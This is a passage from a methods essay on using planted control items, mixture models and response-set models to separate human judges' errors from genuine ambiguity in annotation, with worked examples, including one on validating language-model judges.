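More control items reduce the numerator of this fraction by measuring the biases better, but they also reduce the denominator by leaving fewer answers for the real items. The best number of control items, *k*, is close to the square root of ℓ, the total number of items a worker answers. A worker who answers 100 items should get 9 controls, and one who answers 400 should get 19, so the share of controls falls as the workload grows.

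Their joint estimator also uses the real items to assess workers, by comparing their answers with other people's. It needs fewer controls, with the best number being roughly ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of items each worker answers and n is the number of real items in the study. If workers answer 100 items each, that is about 5 controls for 400 real items and about 2 for 2,500. For a fixed number of real items, the best number of controls is proportional to ℓ instead of √ℓ.

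The joint estimator is more fragile, however. In one simulation where workers had biases that the model left out, the joint estimator did best when almost half of the items were controls, and even then it was less accurate than the two-stage one. Shared biases are a real concern because comparing workers with one another can't reveal an error they all make. When 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, for example, all of them tended to guess too low. A few known prices can reveal this kind of error.

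Liu and colleagues told reviewers that they expected the square-root rule to hold for discrete answers too, multiplied by a constant that depends on the model. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the rule as practical advice but warns that workers can spot control questions reused from a small pool.

The rule is a poor guide for measuring a baseline error rate because it is designed to give the best estimates on the real items. If ten judges each answer 100 items, it gives about 100 control judgments in total. Five errors among them would give a Wilson interval of 2.2% to 11.2%. To estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points, researchers need around 450 independent control judgments, or 45 per judge, and they need four times as many to halve that margin.

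*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions to monitor annotators whose pay depends on the results. It also recommends that these questions have certain answers and follow the same distribution as the other items. A study of ambiguity may be unable to meet both conditions, because if many of the real items have no certain answer, items that do have one aren't typical.

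### Screening judges without distorting the baseline

Researchers often use control items to exclude careless judges, with good reason. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, simulated 31 workers of varying reliability and tested each on 10 control questions. A selected group of fewer than ten workers gave more accurate combined answers than larger groups of top scorers.

If researchers screen judges with control items and then use the same items to estimate the error rate of the judges who remain, the estimate will tend to be too low. Judges can pass the screening by luck, which won't carry over to other items.

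If judges who all have a true error rate of 10% each see 20 control items, and researchers exclude anyone who makes three or more errors, about 68% of the judges will pass. Those who pass will have an average error rate of 6.2% on the control items, but they will still get 10% of new items wrong.

In practice, some judges are more accurate than others, so screening lowers the average error rate somewhat. Suppose 50 careful judges have a true error rate of 5% and 50 careless ones have a rate of 20%, for an average of 12.5%. With the same cut-off, about 46 careful and 10 careless judges should remain. On the 20 items used for screening, these 56 judges should make about 54 errors in 1,120 judgments, or 4.8%. On 20 new items of the same kind, they should make about 86 errors, or 7.7%. Most of the gap comes from the ten careless judges, who should average 1.6 errors each on the screening items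 and four on the new ones.

Screening really did reduce the error rate, from 12.5% to 7.7%. But a researcher who reported 4.8% would overestimate ambiguity.

The remedy is to screen judges with one set of control items and measure their error rate with another. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the same advice for what they call circular analysis, where researchers use the same data to select cases and to draw conclusions about them. In this example, researchers could screen the judges on 20 items, then mix 20 new ones in with the real reports and estimate the baseline only from the new ones. They have to fix the exclusion rule in advance, because the problem returns if they later drop another judge for doing badly on the measurement items.

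Dividing the original 20 items into two sets of ten would save the judges' time, but it would make both the screening and the measurement less precise. Another option is to screen with attention checks and keep the gold questions for measurement.

Using the same data twice can be valid, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues. Researchers could fit a partial-pooling model to all 100 judges, including those they exclude, to estimate the error rate of those who remain. The model would raise the estimates for judges with suspiciously good records, much as partial pooling lowered the estimate of Clemente's batting rate. But this correction is only as good as the model's assumptions about how judges differ, whereas new control items measure the remaining judges directly.

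## From the baseline to an estimate of ambiguity

Judges in the invented study get 5% of control items wrong and disagree on real reports 30% of the time. To see how much of that disagreement error could cause, suppose two judges independently mark a report that has only one correct verdict. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that one particular judge is wrong and the other right is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%, and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree 9.5% of the time. In general, two independent judges with error rate *e* disagree on an unambiguous item with probability

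2*e*(1 − *e*).

The 9.5% is slightly less than 2*e*, or 10%, because both judges are sometimes wrong on the same item and then agree. Subtracting 9.5% from 30% leaves an excess disagreement of 20.5 percentage points.

The formula assumes that judges are equally reliable, but unequal reliability changes the result little here. If two of the ten judges made all the errors, at a rate of 25% each, errors would cause an average disagreement rate of 9.7% across all 45 pairs, compared with 9.5% if all ten judges erred 5% of the time. The mix of sound and flawed reports matters more. With a false-failure rate of 2% and a false-pass rate of 8%, errors make judges disagree on 3.9% of sound reports and 14.7% of flawed ones. Researchers should therefore subtract about 5 percentage points if 90% of the unambiguous real reports are sound, and about 13.6 if 90% are flawed.

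### Excess disagreement is not the share of ambiguous items

An excess of 20.5 points doesn't mean 20.5% of the reports are ambiguous, because judges often agree on ambiguous reports too. If half the judges read the instructions one way and half the other, two randomly chosen judges will give the same verdict half the time.

Let *a* be the share of real items that are ambiguous and *D_amb* the pairwise disagreement on those items. Total disagreement is then

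*D* = (1 − *a*) × 2*e*(1 − *e*) + *a* × *D_amb*,

which gives

*a* = (*D* − 2*e*(1 − *e*)) / (*D_amb* − 2*e*(1 − *e*)).

If readings split evenly on every ambiguous report, *D_amb* is 50% and *a* is 20.5/40.5, or about 51%. If 80% of judges instead read each ambiguous report one way and 20% the other, errors flip some verdicts each way, so the verdicts split 77 to 23 and two judges disagree about 35% of the time. Each ambiguous report then adds less disagreement, so more of them are needed to produce the same total, and *a* rises to about 79%.

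| Split of readings on ambiguous reports | Disagreement on those reports | Share of reports that must be ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 51% |
| 60–40 | 48% | 53% |
| 70–30 | 44% | 60% |
| 80–20 | 35% | 79% |
| 85–15 | 30% | 99% |
| 90–10 | 24% | impossible |

Ambiguous reports produce the most disagreement when judges split evenly on them, so at least 51% of reports must be ambiguous to fit the data if the 5% error rate holds. Splits of 90 to 10 can't explain the data, because judges would then disagree only 24% of the time even if every report were ambiguous.

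If all ten judges read every report, researchers can use the pattern of verdicts to choose between these rows. If 51% of reports are ambiguous and judges are equally likely to read them either way, judges should be unanimous on about 30% of all reports and divide five to five on about 12%. If 79% are ambiguous and judges read them 80 to 20, judges should be unanimous on about 18% of all reports and divide five to five on only 3.5%. But the pattern doesn't distinguish ambiguity from difficulty, because a flaw that one judge in five misses produces much the same verdicts as an ambiguous report that judges read 80 to 20.

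The even-split case is closely related to kappa. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show that, in their model of easy and hard items, kappa estimates the share of easy items if all annotators flip the same coin on hard ones and the mix of labels is the same for both kinds. If the verdicts in the invented study divide evenly between "fit" and "unfit", kappa is 0.4, which implies that 40% of the reports are easy and 60% are hard. Their model allows no errors on easy items, though they suggest adding them for projects with many annotators. With a 5% error rate, the easy share becomes

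(1 − 2*D*) / (1 − 2*e*)² = 0.4/0.81,

or 49%, which leaves the same 51% as before. Ignoring errors would therefore have overstated the share of ambiguous reports by about nine points.

The formula attributes the excess to particular reports, but it could also come from particular judges. One judge might always take "fit to send" to mean "free of typos", while the others care only about the figures. Chew and colleagues found that the apparent source of disagreement depended on what they counted as an error. When they took the consensus label as correct, annotators were about nine times as likely to mislabel ambiguous items as other items. They identified the ambiguous items from the annotation patterns, so one would expect some link. When they used each annotator's own later assessment as the standard, disagreement came mainly from the annotators' stable habits.

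Researchers should therefore check whether the same judges usually give the stricter verdict when judges disagree. If so, a single clarification of the instructions might remove much of the excess disagreement.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The Wilson interval for the baseline error rate runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. If judges split evenly on ambiguous items, the ambiguous share is about 55% at the low end of that interval and about 40% at the high end. The estimate would reach zero at an error rate of about 18%. If the judges are a sample from a larger pool and a few of them made most of the errors, the wider interval of 1.5% to 15% applies, and the ambiguous share could be from 18% to 57%.

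The 30% disagreement rate is also an estimate. If the study had sampled other reports and found 27%, the estimated ambiguous share would have been 43% instead of 51%. Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly resampling both the real reports and the control items and recalculating *a* each time.

These intervals cover only sampling error. The choice between an even split and an 80–20 split changes the estimate by 28 points, and adding more control items won't reduce that difference.

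### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges may not make their errors independently. If *r* is the correlation between two judges' errors, the chance that both are wrong on the same item is *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*), and they disagree on an unambiguous item with probability

2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*).

When *r* = 0, this is the original formula. When *r* = 1, the judges make their errors on the same items, so error causes no disagreement, however often they are wrong. In the invented study, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the disagreement caused by error from 9.5% to about 6.7%. This raises the excess to 23.3 points and the even-split estimate of ambiguity from 51% to 54%. If errors are positively correlated, researchers who assume independence will therefore subtract too much and underestimate ambiguity.

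Judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges never communicate, because some items are harder than others. Suppose one in ten unambiguous reports is hard, and each judge gets the hard ones wrong half the time and the rest always right. The judges' average error rate is 5%, but two judges disagree on only 5% of unambiguous reports, which is less than if their errors were independent.

If all the judges see the same control items, researchers can count how often pairs of judges disagree on the controls and subtract that figure, without estimating *r*. Suppose that eight of the ten errors were on the same control item and the other two were on separate items. The pairwise disagreement on the 20 controls would be only 3.8%, although the error rate is still 5%. Subtracting 3.8% gives an even-split estimate of 57%. But a single item accounts for nearly half of the 3.8%, so another set of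 controls could give a very different figure. If each judge sees different control items, researchers can't count disagreements on them.

Shared mistakes on the real reports are harder to deal with because they look like agreement. If all ten judges miss the same wrong total in a report, the report gets ten matching verdicts and appears completely clear. A low *D* therefore doesn't show that the judges are accurate or that the reports are easy.

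### Numerical scores

For scores from 0 to 100, researchers can use squared differences instead of the rate of disagreement. If each judge's score equals the correct score plus independent random error with variance σ², two judges' scores have an average squared difference of 2σ². Suppose the typical error on control items is 6 points, which makes the baseline 72, and the average squared difference on real items is 200. Half of the excess of 128 is 64, which is the variance in the judges' readings of the same item, so their readings typically differ from the average reading by about 8 points.

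Estimating σ² is hard because few items have one correct score. Repeated items don't help enough, because they can't be used to detect that one judge scores everything ten points lower than another. Researchers must decide whether to count such differences as error or as different readings of the scale.

Another approach, used in *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), is to ask judges for a range and use its width as a measure of ambiguity. The paper measures disagreement by comparing the actual overlap between ranges with the overlap expected for ranges of that size. This also subtracts a baseline, but the baseline comes from the widths of the ranges rather than from an error rate.

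Without a baseline for error, a few mistakes can make a case look ambiguous. *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark on how urgently patients need care, uses ratings from up to five people on a four-level scale. It classes a case as ambiguous if the squared distance between ratings, averaged over all pairs, is above 0.75. If four raters agree and the fifth is one level away, the average is 0.4, and the case counts as a consensus. If the fifth is two levels away, the average is 1.6, so one wrong click can make a clear case count as ambiguous. Raters can also choose a boundary between two levels, which counts as agreeing with either, so those who find both levels reasonable don't add to the apparent disagreement.

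### From judges' readings to their verdicts

The subtraction treats each report as either clear or ambiguous. A more detailed model starts from the set of verdicts that each judge finds reasonable for an item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this the judge's response set. With yes-or-no verdicts, there are three possible sets: only yes, only no, or both.

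For each item, their model is

**O** = **F**(**E****θ***).

**θ*** gives the share of judges who would consistently endorse each response set if they worked carefully. The error matrix **E** gives the chance that a judge who would endorse one set endorses another because of a slip or an overlooked option. The forced-choice matrix **F** gives the chance that a judge who endorses a given set picks each verdict when the form allows only one. Multiplying all three gives **O**, the share of judges who mark each verdict.

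Suppose 50% of careful judges would accept only "fit" as the verdict on a report, 20% would accept only "unfit", and 30% would accept either. Suppose also that 5% of the judges who accept a single verdict mistakenly endorse the opposite one. Then 48.5% of all judges endorse only "fit", 21.5% endorse only "unfit", and 30% endorse either. If the judges who would accept either verdict choose by coin toss, researchers will see only that 63.5% of judges marked the report "fit" and 36.5% marked it "unfit".

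Control items give some information about **E** because researchers know which response set careful judges should have on each item. These items provide the false-failure and false-pass rates.

But the error matrix for three response sets contains six independent numbers, and yes-or-no verdicts on control items give only two. A judge who marks a sound report "unfit" may have firmly rejected it, or may have wrongly thought both verdicts reasonable and then picked "unfit". Researchers can tell these mistakes apart, and estimate four of the six numbers, if they also ask judges to tick every verdict they find reasonable. The other two numbers measure how often judges overlook one verdict when both are reasonable. To estimate these, researchers would need items known to be ambiguous, which ordinary control items are chosen not to be.

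The model also depends on what counts as an error. **θ*** describes the verdicts judges would consistently endorse when working carefully, whether or not those verdicts are correct. A judge who would miss the leap-year bug in a date program however carefully they looked would consistently endorse "pass". The model treats this ability error as part of the judge's reading, and **E** covers only departures from that reading. An estimate of **θ*** could therefore show a real division among judges without showing that the instructions allow both verdicts.

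To keep the model manageable, Guerdan and colleagues assume that, for a given item, all judges with the same careful response set have the same chance of each error, and all judges with the same observed set resolve it in the same way when they have to choose. They acknowledge that real judges may differ more than this. The error matrix can vary from item to item, so the model doesn't guarantee that errors on control items resemble those on real ones.

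### Why forced choices can hide the readings

Even if nobody makes mistakes, forced choices may not reveal what judges think. Suppose 65% of judges mark a report "fit" and 35% mark it "unfit", and that anyone who would accept either verdict tosses a fair coin. Each of these sets of readings produces exactly those verdicts:

| Accept only "fit" | Accept only "unfit" | Accept either |
|---|---|---|
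| 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 70% |

In the top row, the judges all have firm views but disagree. In the bottom row, nobody would object to "fit", and every "unfit" verdict comes from a coin toss. Neither collecting more verdicts nor knowing that the coin is fair will show which row is right.

Guerdan and colleagues prove in general that, with no rater error, researchers can recover the distribution of response sets from forced choices if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the instructions tell judges how to choose when they find several verdicts reasonable. The proof compares the number of unknowns with the number of independent equations. With two verdicts and three response sets, the column of **F** for judges who would accept either verdict is a mixture of the other two columns, so it adds an unknown but no independent equation.

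The theorem still applies after subtracting the baseline. The subtraction can show that judges disagree more than errors would explain, but not whether they hold opposing views or would mostly accept either verdict. It also misses ambiguity when every judge thinks a report could reasonably go either way but gives the AI system the benefit of the doubt. The judges then agree completely, so the report counts as unambiguous.

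Comparing only verdicts can mislead researchers who check a language model against human judges. In an example that Guerdan and colleagues construct, 40% of people accept only the first of two options, 50% accept only the second, and 10% accept both. Those who accept both always choose the second, so the verdicts of the whole group split 40 to 60. One model judge accepts only the second option 60% of the time and both options 40% of the time. It always chooses the first when it accepts both, so its verdicts also split 40 to 60. Another model accepts the same options as people at the same rates, but it chooses the first when it accepts both, so its verdicts split 50 to 50. Judged by verdicts alone, the first model matches people perfectly, even though it differs from them in which options it accepts.

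Real models vary in how they resolve such cases. In a task on whether summaries were fluent, some models that marked a summary "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time. For other models, the figure was 53%. In the published version of the paper, which covers nine models and 11 tasks, Guerdan and colleagues put the largest loss in performance from choosing a judge in the usual way at 31%, not 34%. They didn't have people's response sets for these tasks, so they tried a range of assumptions about them, and the size of the loss depends on those assumptions.

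The paper's preferred remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell judges to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. In the simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on an underspecified one. If researchers already have forced-choice verdicts, they can ask for both a forced choice and a full response set on a small sample, then use the relation between the two to correct the rest. In the experiments, about 100 such pairs worked almost as well as the full response sets.

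Control items are still useful when judges can answer "either", because the theorem assumes that judges make no errors. Judges may choose "either" to avoid checking carefully. If they choose it on 4% of clear control reports and 34% of real ones, laziness or confusion probably explains some of the 34%, though the comparison again assumes that judges behave the same way on both.

### When judges' errors matter most

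Guerdan and colleagues also simulated human errors to see how much they would affect the choice of a model judge. They created 50 judge systems, each a randomly altered copy of the human response sets, and ranked them by their agreement with human ratings on 100 items. Then they added errors to the human ratings and ranked the systems again.

The two rankings stayed very similar when the researchers compared full distributions of ratings, even with high error rates. Every judge system was compared with the same faulty human ratings, so the errors tended to affect their scores in similar ways. Rankings based only on whether a system matched the most common human verdict were less stable, especially when the errors favoured one option. Differences in how people and models resolved forced choices distorted the rankings more than human error did.

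The simulation's design made the rankings more likely to stay correct, though, because the researchers altered the judge systems at random, without regard to the human errors. If people tend to miss wrong figures in well-written reports, and one model judge makes the same mistake, the human errors will make that model look better than a more careful one. The paper's mathematics allows such reversals.

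Human error had a larger effect when the researchers used the ratings to estimate prevalence, the share of outputs with a certain property. The effect was largest when errors favoured one verdict. When errors were balanced, even error rates of 40% or more had a limited effect.

Suppose a study counts a report as unfit if more than half of the judges would mark it unfit, and 52% of careful judges would. With a 5% error rate in both directions, the share marking it unfit falls to 51.8%, and the report still counts as unfit. Equal error rates move the share towards 50% but not past it. With a false-pass rate of 8% and a false-failure rate of 2%, the average error rate is still 5%, but the share falls to 48.8% and the report now counts as fit.

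Forced choices can also distort prevalence estimates. In a case study of toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues calculated that if 5% of the raters who marked a comment "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic comments would double. Control items with one clear answer would not have revealed this problem, because on those items a careful rater never has to choose between two reasonable verdicts.

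## Estimating easy-item errors without planted items

Planted items take up judges' time, and judges may recognise them. If each real item already has many verdicts, researchers can try to estimate the baseline error rate from those verdicts instead. When 19 of 20 judges mark a report "fit", the twentieth probably made a mistake. If researchers can identify the easy items among the real ones, they can measure how often judges get them wrong.

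The simplest way to find the easy items is to set a cut-off, but this partly fixes the answer in advance. For Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, 20 students decided whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier one. A word counted as easy if at most two students said it was related, or at least 17 did. Just over half of the words met this test, and only about 4% of the verdicts on them went against the majority. But the cut-off guarantees a low figure, because a word on which four students slipped doesn't count as easy, so their errors disappear from the estimate. (The researchers wanted the groups for training a classifier, not for measuring errors.)

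### Items as biased coins

A mixture model doesn't need a cut-off. It extends Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's 2009 model, in which judges toss a fair coin on hard items, by letting them make errors on easy items too. Each item belongs to one of a few hidden types, and the probability that a judge answers "yes" depends on the type. For example, judges might answer "yes" 90% of the time on items where the right answer is clearly "yes", which means a 10% error rate on those items.

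Nobody knows in advance which item belongs to which type, but the types produce different patterns of verdicts. With ten verdicts per item, most unanimous items will be easy, and most items that split five to five will have a nearly fair coin. If type *t* makes up a share θ_*t* of the items and its coin lands on "yes" with probability *p_t*, the expected share of items with exactly *j* "yes" verdicts out of *n* is

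Σ_*t* θ_*t* × C(*n*, *j*) × *p_t*^*j* × (1 − *p_t*)^(*n*−*j*),

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* verdicts out of *n*. Researchers look for the shares and biases that best match the observed counts. They usually start with two types and add a third only if two don't fit.

A model with three types has five unknowns: three biases and two shares, since the third share is whatever remains. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) gives the general rule that *K* types need at least 2*K* − 1 verdicts per item, so three types need at least five. The Remote Labor Index has three judges per project, so it could support only two types.

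### A study of 800 sentence pairs

*Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2010) applied this model to 800 items from the first Recognizing Textual Entailment benchmark. Each item asks whether a statement follows from a short text. For example, the statement that the Beatles performed at the Cavern Club follows from a text about what the club paid them for their sessions.

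The researchers recruited 441 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 20 verdicts on each item for a total of $80. The verdicts came in two batches of ten per item, and the researchers planned to fit the model to one batch and check it on the other. But a three-type model that fitted one batch well failed on the other, even though the instructions, examples and pay were the same. The researchers suggest that different kinds of workers may have been online at different times. They pooled the 20 verdicts on each item and randomly split them into two new samples of ten.

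On the first new sample, the best two-type model had 431 items with a 24% chance of a "yes" and 369 with an 87% chance, but it fitted badly. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed counts, was 73.7. Researchers would normally reject the model at 14.1.

The two-type model can't produce enough even splits and enough unanimous verdicts at the same time. When fitted, it predicts that about 23 items will split five to five and about 29 will get ten "no" verdicts. The three-type model, which matches the data well, predicts about 47 even splits and 38 items with ten "no" verdicts. Moving both types' chances of a "no" closer to 50% in the two-type model would produce more even splits but even fewer unanimous items.

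In the three-type model, 343 items had a 19.8% chance of a "yes", 298 had an 89.4% chance and 159 had a 54.9% chance. If the correct answer is "no" for the first type and "yes" for the second, about 20% of workers' answers to the first type and 11% to the second were wrong. Workers answered the other 159 items, a fifth of the total, almost at random. The chi-squared statistic was only 5.1, and if the model were true, chance would produce a mismatch at least that large about 40% of the time.

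The same model, unchanged, also fitted the second sample, so the researchers hadn't just fitted the accidents of one sample. But because the random split had mixed the two batches together, this fit doesn't show that the error rates hold for other workers, and the original batches suggest that the rates don't.

### Could differences between workers explain the pattern?

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman concluded that differences between workers, such as some being careless, couldn't be the only explanation for the even splits. They tested a model with only two types of item, in which each worker could have a different coin. They argued that the number of "yes" verdicts under this model would roughly follow two overlapping bell curves. The best pair of curves fitted poorly, with a chi-squared statistic of 36.8 against a limit of 11.1.

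The bell curves are a rough approximation. One is centred on 9.07 "yes" verdicts and extends well past ten, the highest possible count, so some of the poor fit may come from the shape of the curve. But a simpler argument supports the same conclusion. If each item's ten workers are a fresh random draw from a large pool, the differences between workers average out, and the counts follow the two-coin model that had already failed.

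Careless workers did matter in an earlier dataset, which another team had collected from 164 workers, with ten verdicts on each of the same 800 items. The three-type model didn't fit these verdicts. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman kept its values for diligent workers and added "lazy" workers, who have the same chance of saying "yes" to every item. In the best fit, 21% of workers were lazy and said "yes" 74% of the time. This model narrowly passed the test (14.6 against a limit of 15.5).

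Adding these lazy workers would raise the average error rate from 20% to about 31% on clear "no" items, and from 11% to about 14% on clear "yes" items. The researchers suspect that pay and screening explain the difference, since they had paid more and accepted only workers with good records. Whatever the cause, researchers can't apply one group's baseline to another.

### How much disagreement comes from easy items

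Putting each coin's bias into the earlier formula, 2*p*(1 − *p*), shows how much each type contributes to disagreement.

| Type | Items | Chance of "yes" | Pairwise disagreement | Share of all disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" | 343 | 19.8% | 31.7% | 45% |
| Clear "yes" | 298 | 89.4% | 18.9% | 23% |
| Near-random | 159 | 54.9% | 49.5% | 32% |

Pairwise disagreement is about 30.5% over all 800 items and 25.8% over the 641 easy ones. Errors on easy items therefore account for about two thirds of all disagreement, even though pairs of judges disagree almost half the time on the remaining fifth of the items.

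Subtracting 25.8% from 30.5% leaves an excess of 4.7 percentage points. The excess is much smaller than the near-random items' share of disagreement because judges would have disagreed on many of those items even if they had been easy. As in the general formula for the ambiguous share, dividing the excess by the gap between 49.5% and 25.8% gives 20%, the share of near-random items.

This calculation illustrates the subtraction but doesn't test it. The answer has to be 20% because every number in the calculation comes from the same fitted model. To test the subtraction, researchers could add new sentence pairs with undisputed answers and check whether workers got about 20% of the "no" pairs and 11% of the "yes" pairs wrong.

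The invented study has almost the same total disagreement, 30%, but its judges get only 5% of control items wrong. About two thirds of its disagreement is excess, compared with less than a sixth here, so we can learn very little about ambiguity from the total alone.

The number of near-random items is also uncertain. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that a model with only 110 of them still fitted acceptably, while one with 100 did not. With 110, errors on easy items would account for more than three quarters of the disagreement. (The published counts for that model add up to 810 items instead of 800, so this figure is approximate.)

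### What the near-random items look like

Somebody has to read the near-random items to find out whether they are ambiguous or only too difficult for these judges. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman looked at some that received four to seven "yes" verdicts out of ten in both original batches and in the earlier dataset.

Two of these items seem ambiguous. In one, the text calls Saudi Arabia the world's biggest oil producer, and the statement says that it is the biggest exporter, which is likely but not certain. The benchmark's original guidelines accepted "very probable" inferences, but the simplified instructions for workers didn't mention them, so workers had to decide for themselves how likely an inference had to be. In the other item, Bush returns to the White House, and the statement says that he left it. He must have left at some point, but the statement could also mean that he was leaving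 at the time.

A third text says that Sirhan shot Kennedy, and the statement says that Sirhan killed him. Experts had marked the statement as true. But the instructions told workers to assume that they knew nothing beyond the text, and people can survive being shot, so "no" looks like the right answer. A worker who followed the instructions would then disagree with the experts, though the disagreement might suggest that the item was difficult for workers who didn't know the history.

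The benchmark's organisers had removed about 400 items on which two experts disagreed or which otherwise looked controversial, yet the workers' answers were near-random on about a fifth of the remaining items. Some of these items may be hard only for non-experts. Others may have stayed in the benchmark because two experts can agree by chance, as the researchers' 2009 calculation showed, or because computational linguists tend to read sentences in similar ways.

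If experts also chose between two answers at random on 110 of the 800 items, a new expert should disagree with the official answers on about 55 items and agree on the other 93%. Experts who re-annotated parts of the benchmark agreed with 91% to 96% of the official answers. This is weak evidence of random choice, because experts who made ordinary mistakes on about 7% of all items would also agree on about 93%.

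### Dawid-Skene and GLAD

Two well-known models also estimate error rates without known answers, but they let the rates differ between judges. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) gave each judge a separate table of how likely that judge is to give each verdict for each true answer. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues describe this in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* as the first model-based approach to annotation that they know of. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a judge finds all items with the same true answer equally hard.

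*Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, presents GLAD, a model that drops that assumption and estimates each item's difficulty as well as each judge's skill. A judge gives the correct verdict with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the judge's skill and β is the item's easiness. When β is close to zero, even a skilled judge is right only about half the time. Whitehill and colleagues call such an item "very ambiguous", but in the model it still has one true label, so GLAD can't separate ambiguity from difficulty either.

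### Comparison with planted items

With the mixture model, nobody has to write control items, and judges can't spot the easy items as controls because they are ordinary real items. If a study already needs ten verdicts per item, the estimate requires no extra verdicts. Otherwise it requires many. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman fitted their model to 8,000 verdicts, while the invented study has only 200 control judgments.

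Even ten verdicts per item don't reliably identify which items are near-random. At the fitted values, about 37% of near-random items should split at least seven to three by chance, and about one in five of the items that split five to five should be easy.

A more serious problem is that, without planted flaws, the model has no independent evidence of which verdicts are wrong. Some of the 343 "easy" items with a 20% error rate could be ambiguous items that split judges 80 to 20, in which case part of the disagreement attributed to error would come from ambiguity. The model can also mistake the wrong answer for the correct one. If eight judges in ten miss a bug and pass a faulty program, the model treats the program as an easy "pass" and counts the two judges who found the bug as wrong.

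The model also assumes that verdicts on items of the same type are independent. Zhang and Martinez tested a two-type version on ten verdicts per item from each of seven language models. A language model tends to repeat its mistakes, so on the balanced part of the benchmark the ten verdicts were worth fewer than two independent ones. The mixture model treated this consistency as accuracy, so it underestimated the sum of the false-pass and false-failure rates in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points. Letting the coin's bias vary between items of the same type reduced the typical error to 13 points. Different people probably share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one language model, but shared mistakes can bias the estimate for people too.

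A model can fit the data well even when its assumptions are wrong. Researchers who evaluate medical tests face this problem when they compare several imperfect tests without knowing who is ill. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that wrong assumptions about how the tests' errors are related can bias the estimated error rates, and that checks of fit may not reveal the problem when there are few tests. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) reports that rival models are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Ten verdicts per item may also be too few to distinguish three separate types from a smooth range of difficulty.

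Small choices in preparing the data can also change the result. For *Unequal Voices* (2025), three people rated each role-play text written by a language model as queer or non-queer, with "undecided" as the midpoint. The researchers then tested whether they needed a separate type for ambiguous texts. For one model's non-queer texts, they needed it if they counted "undecided" as non-queer, but not if they counted it as queer.

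Adding some known answers makes the estimates more reliable. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that knowing the diagnosis in even a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to assumptions about how tests' errors are related. Researchers could do the same for judges by including planted items in the mixture model and fixing their correct answers.

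But the medical remedy works best when the known cases are typical of the rest. Zhang and Martinez, for example, require researchers to choose the labelled items without regard to their true answers or the verdicts on them. Researchers instead choose control items for being clear, so these items can help determine the error rates of the easy types but give no direct information about the near-random type.

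## Why easy items reveal only some kinds of error

Because control items are usually easy, the baseline error rate mostly reflects lapses rather than ability errors. Adding more easy items would measure lapses more precisely but reveal nothing about ability errors.

### The psychometric function

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has a formula that separates the two kinds of error. The psychometric function gives the chance that someone answers correctly as a task gets easier, for example as a faint light gets brighter:

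P(correct) = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*)*F*.

The guessing rate, *g*, is the chance of being right without any useful information. The lapse rate, *l*, is the chance of being wrong however easy the item is. *F* rises from 0 to 1 as the item gets easier. People do no better than guessing when *F* is 0, and are wrong only because of lapses when it is 1.

Suppose a judge in the invented study stops paying attention on 10% of the reports and tosses a coin to decide on those. Half of the tosses give the wrong verdict, so the lapse rate is 5%. On the other 90%, the judge finds the right verdict with probability *F* and tosses a coin otherwise, so the guessing rate is 50%. On the control items *F* is 1, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time. On reports where *F* is 0.7, the chance of a correct verdict is

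0.5 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.815,

so the judge is wrong 18.5% of the time. Lapses account for 5 of those percentage points and difficulty for the other 13.5.

If two such judges make errors independently, they disagree on 2 × 0.185 × 0.815, or about 30%, of these reports. Their errors would account for all the disagreement in the invented study, even if no report were ambiguous. Researchers who subtracted the usual 9.5% would still conclude that at least half of the reports were ambiguous.

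| *F* | One judge is wrong | Two judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 18.5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 40% |

Disagreement is somewhat lower because real reports vary in difficulty. If half of them were as easy as the control items and *F* was 0.4 on the rest, judges would still be wrong 18.5% of the time on average, but they would disagree on only 26.5% of reports because their errors would cluster on the same reports. Even then, only 3.5 of the 30 points would need another explanation.

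The coin toss is realistic when someone has to choose between two options and has no idea which is right. But a judge who finds nothing wrong with a report will usually mark it "fit", so *g* may be close to 0 for reports with a hidden flaw. With the same 5% lapse rate and an *F* of 0.7, judges would wrongly pass 33.5% of these reports and disagree on about 45% of them. On control items with obvious flaws, they would be wrong only 5% of the time.

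### How psychophysicists came to measure lapses

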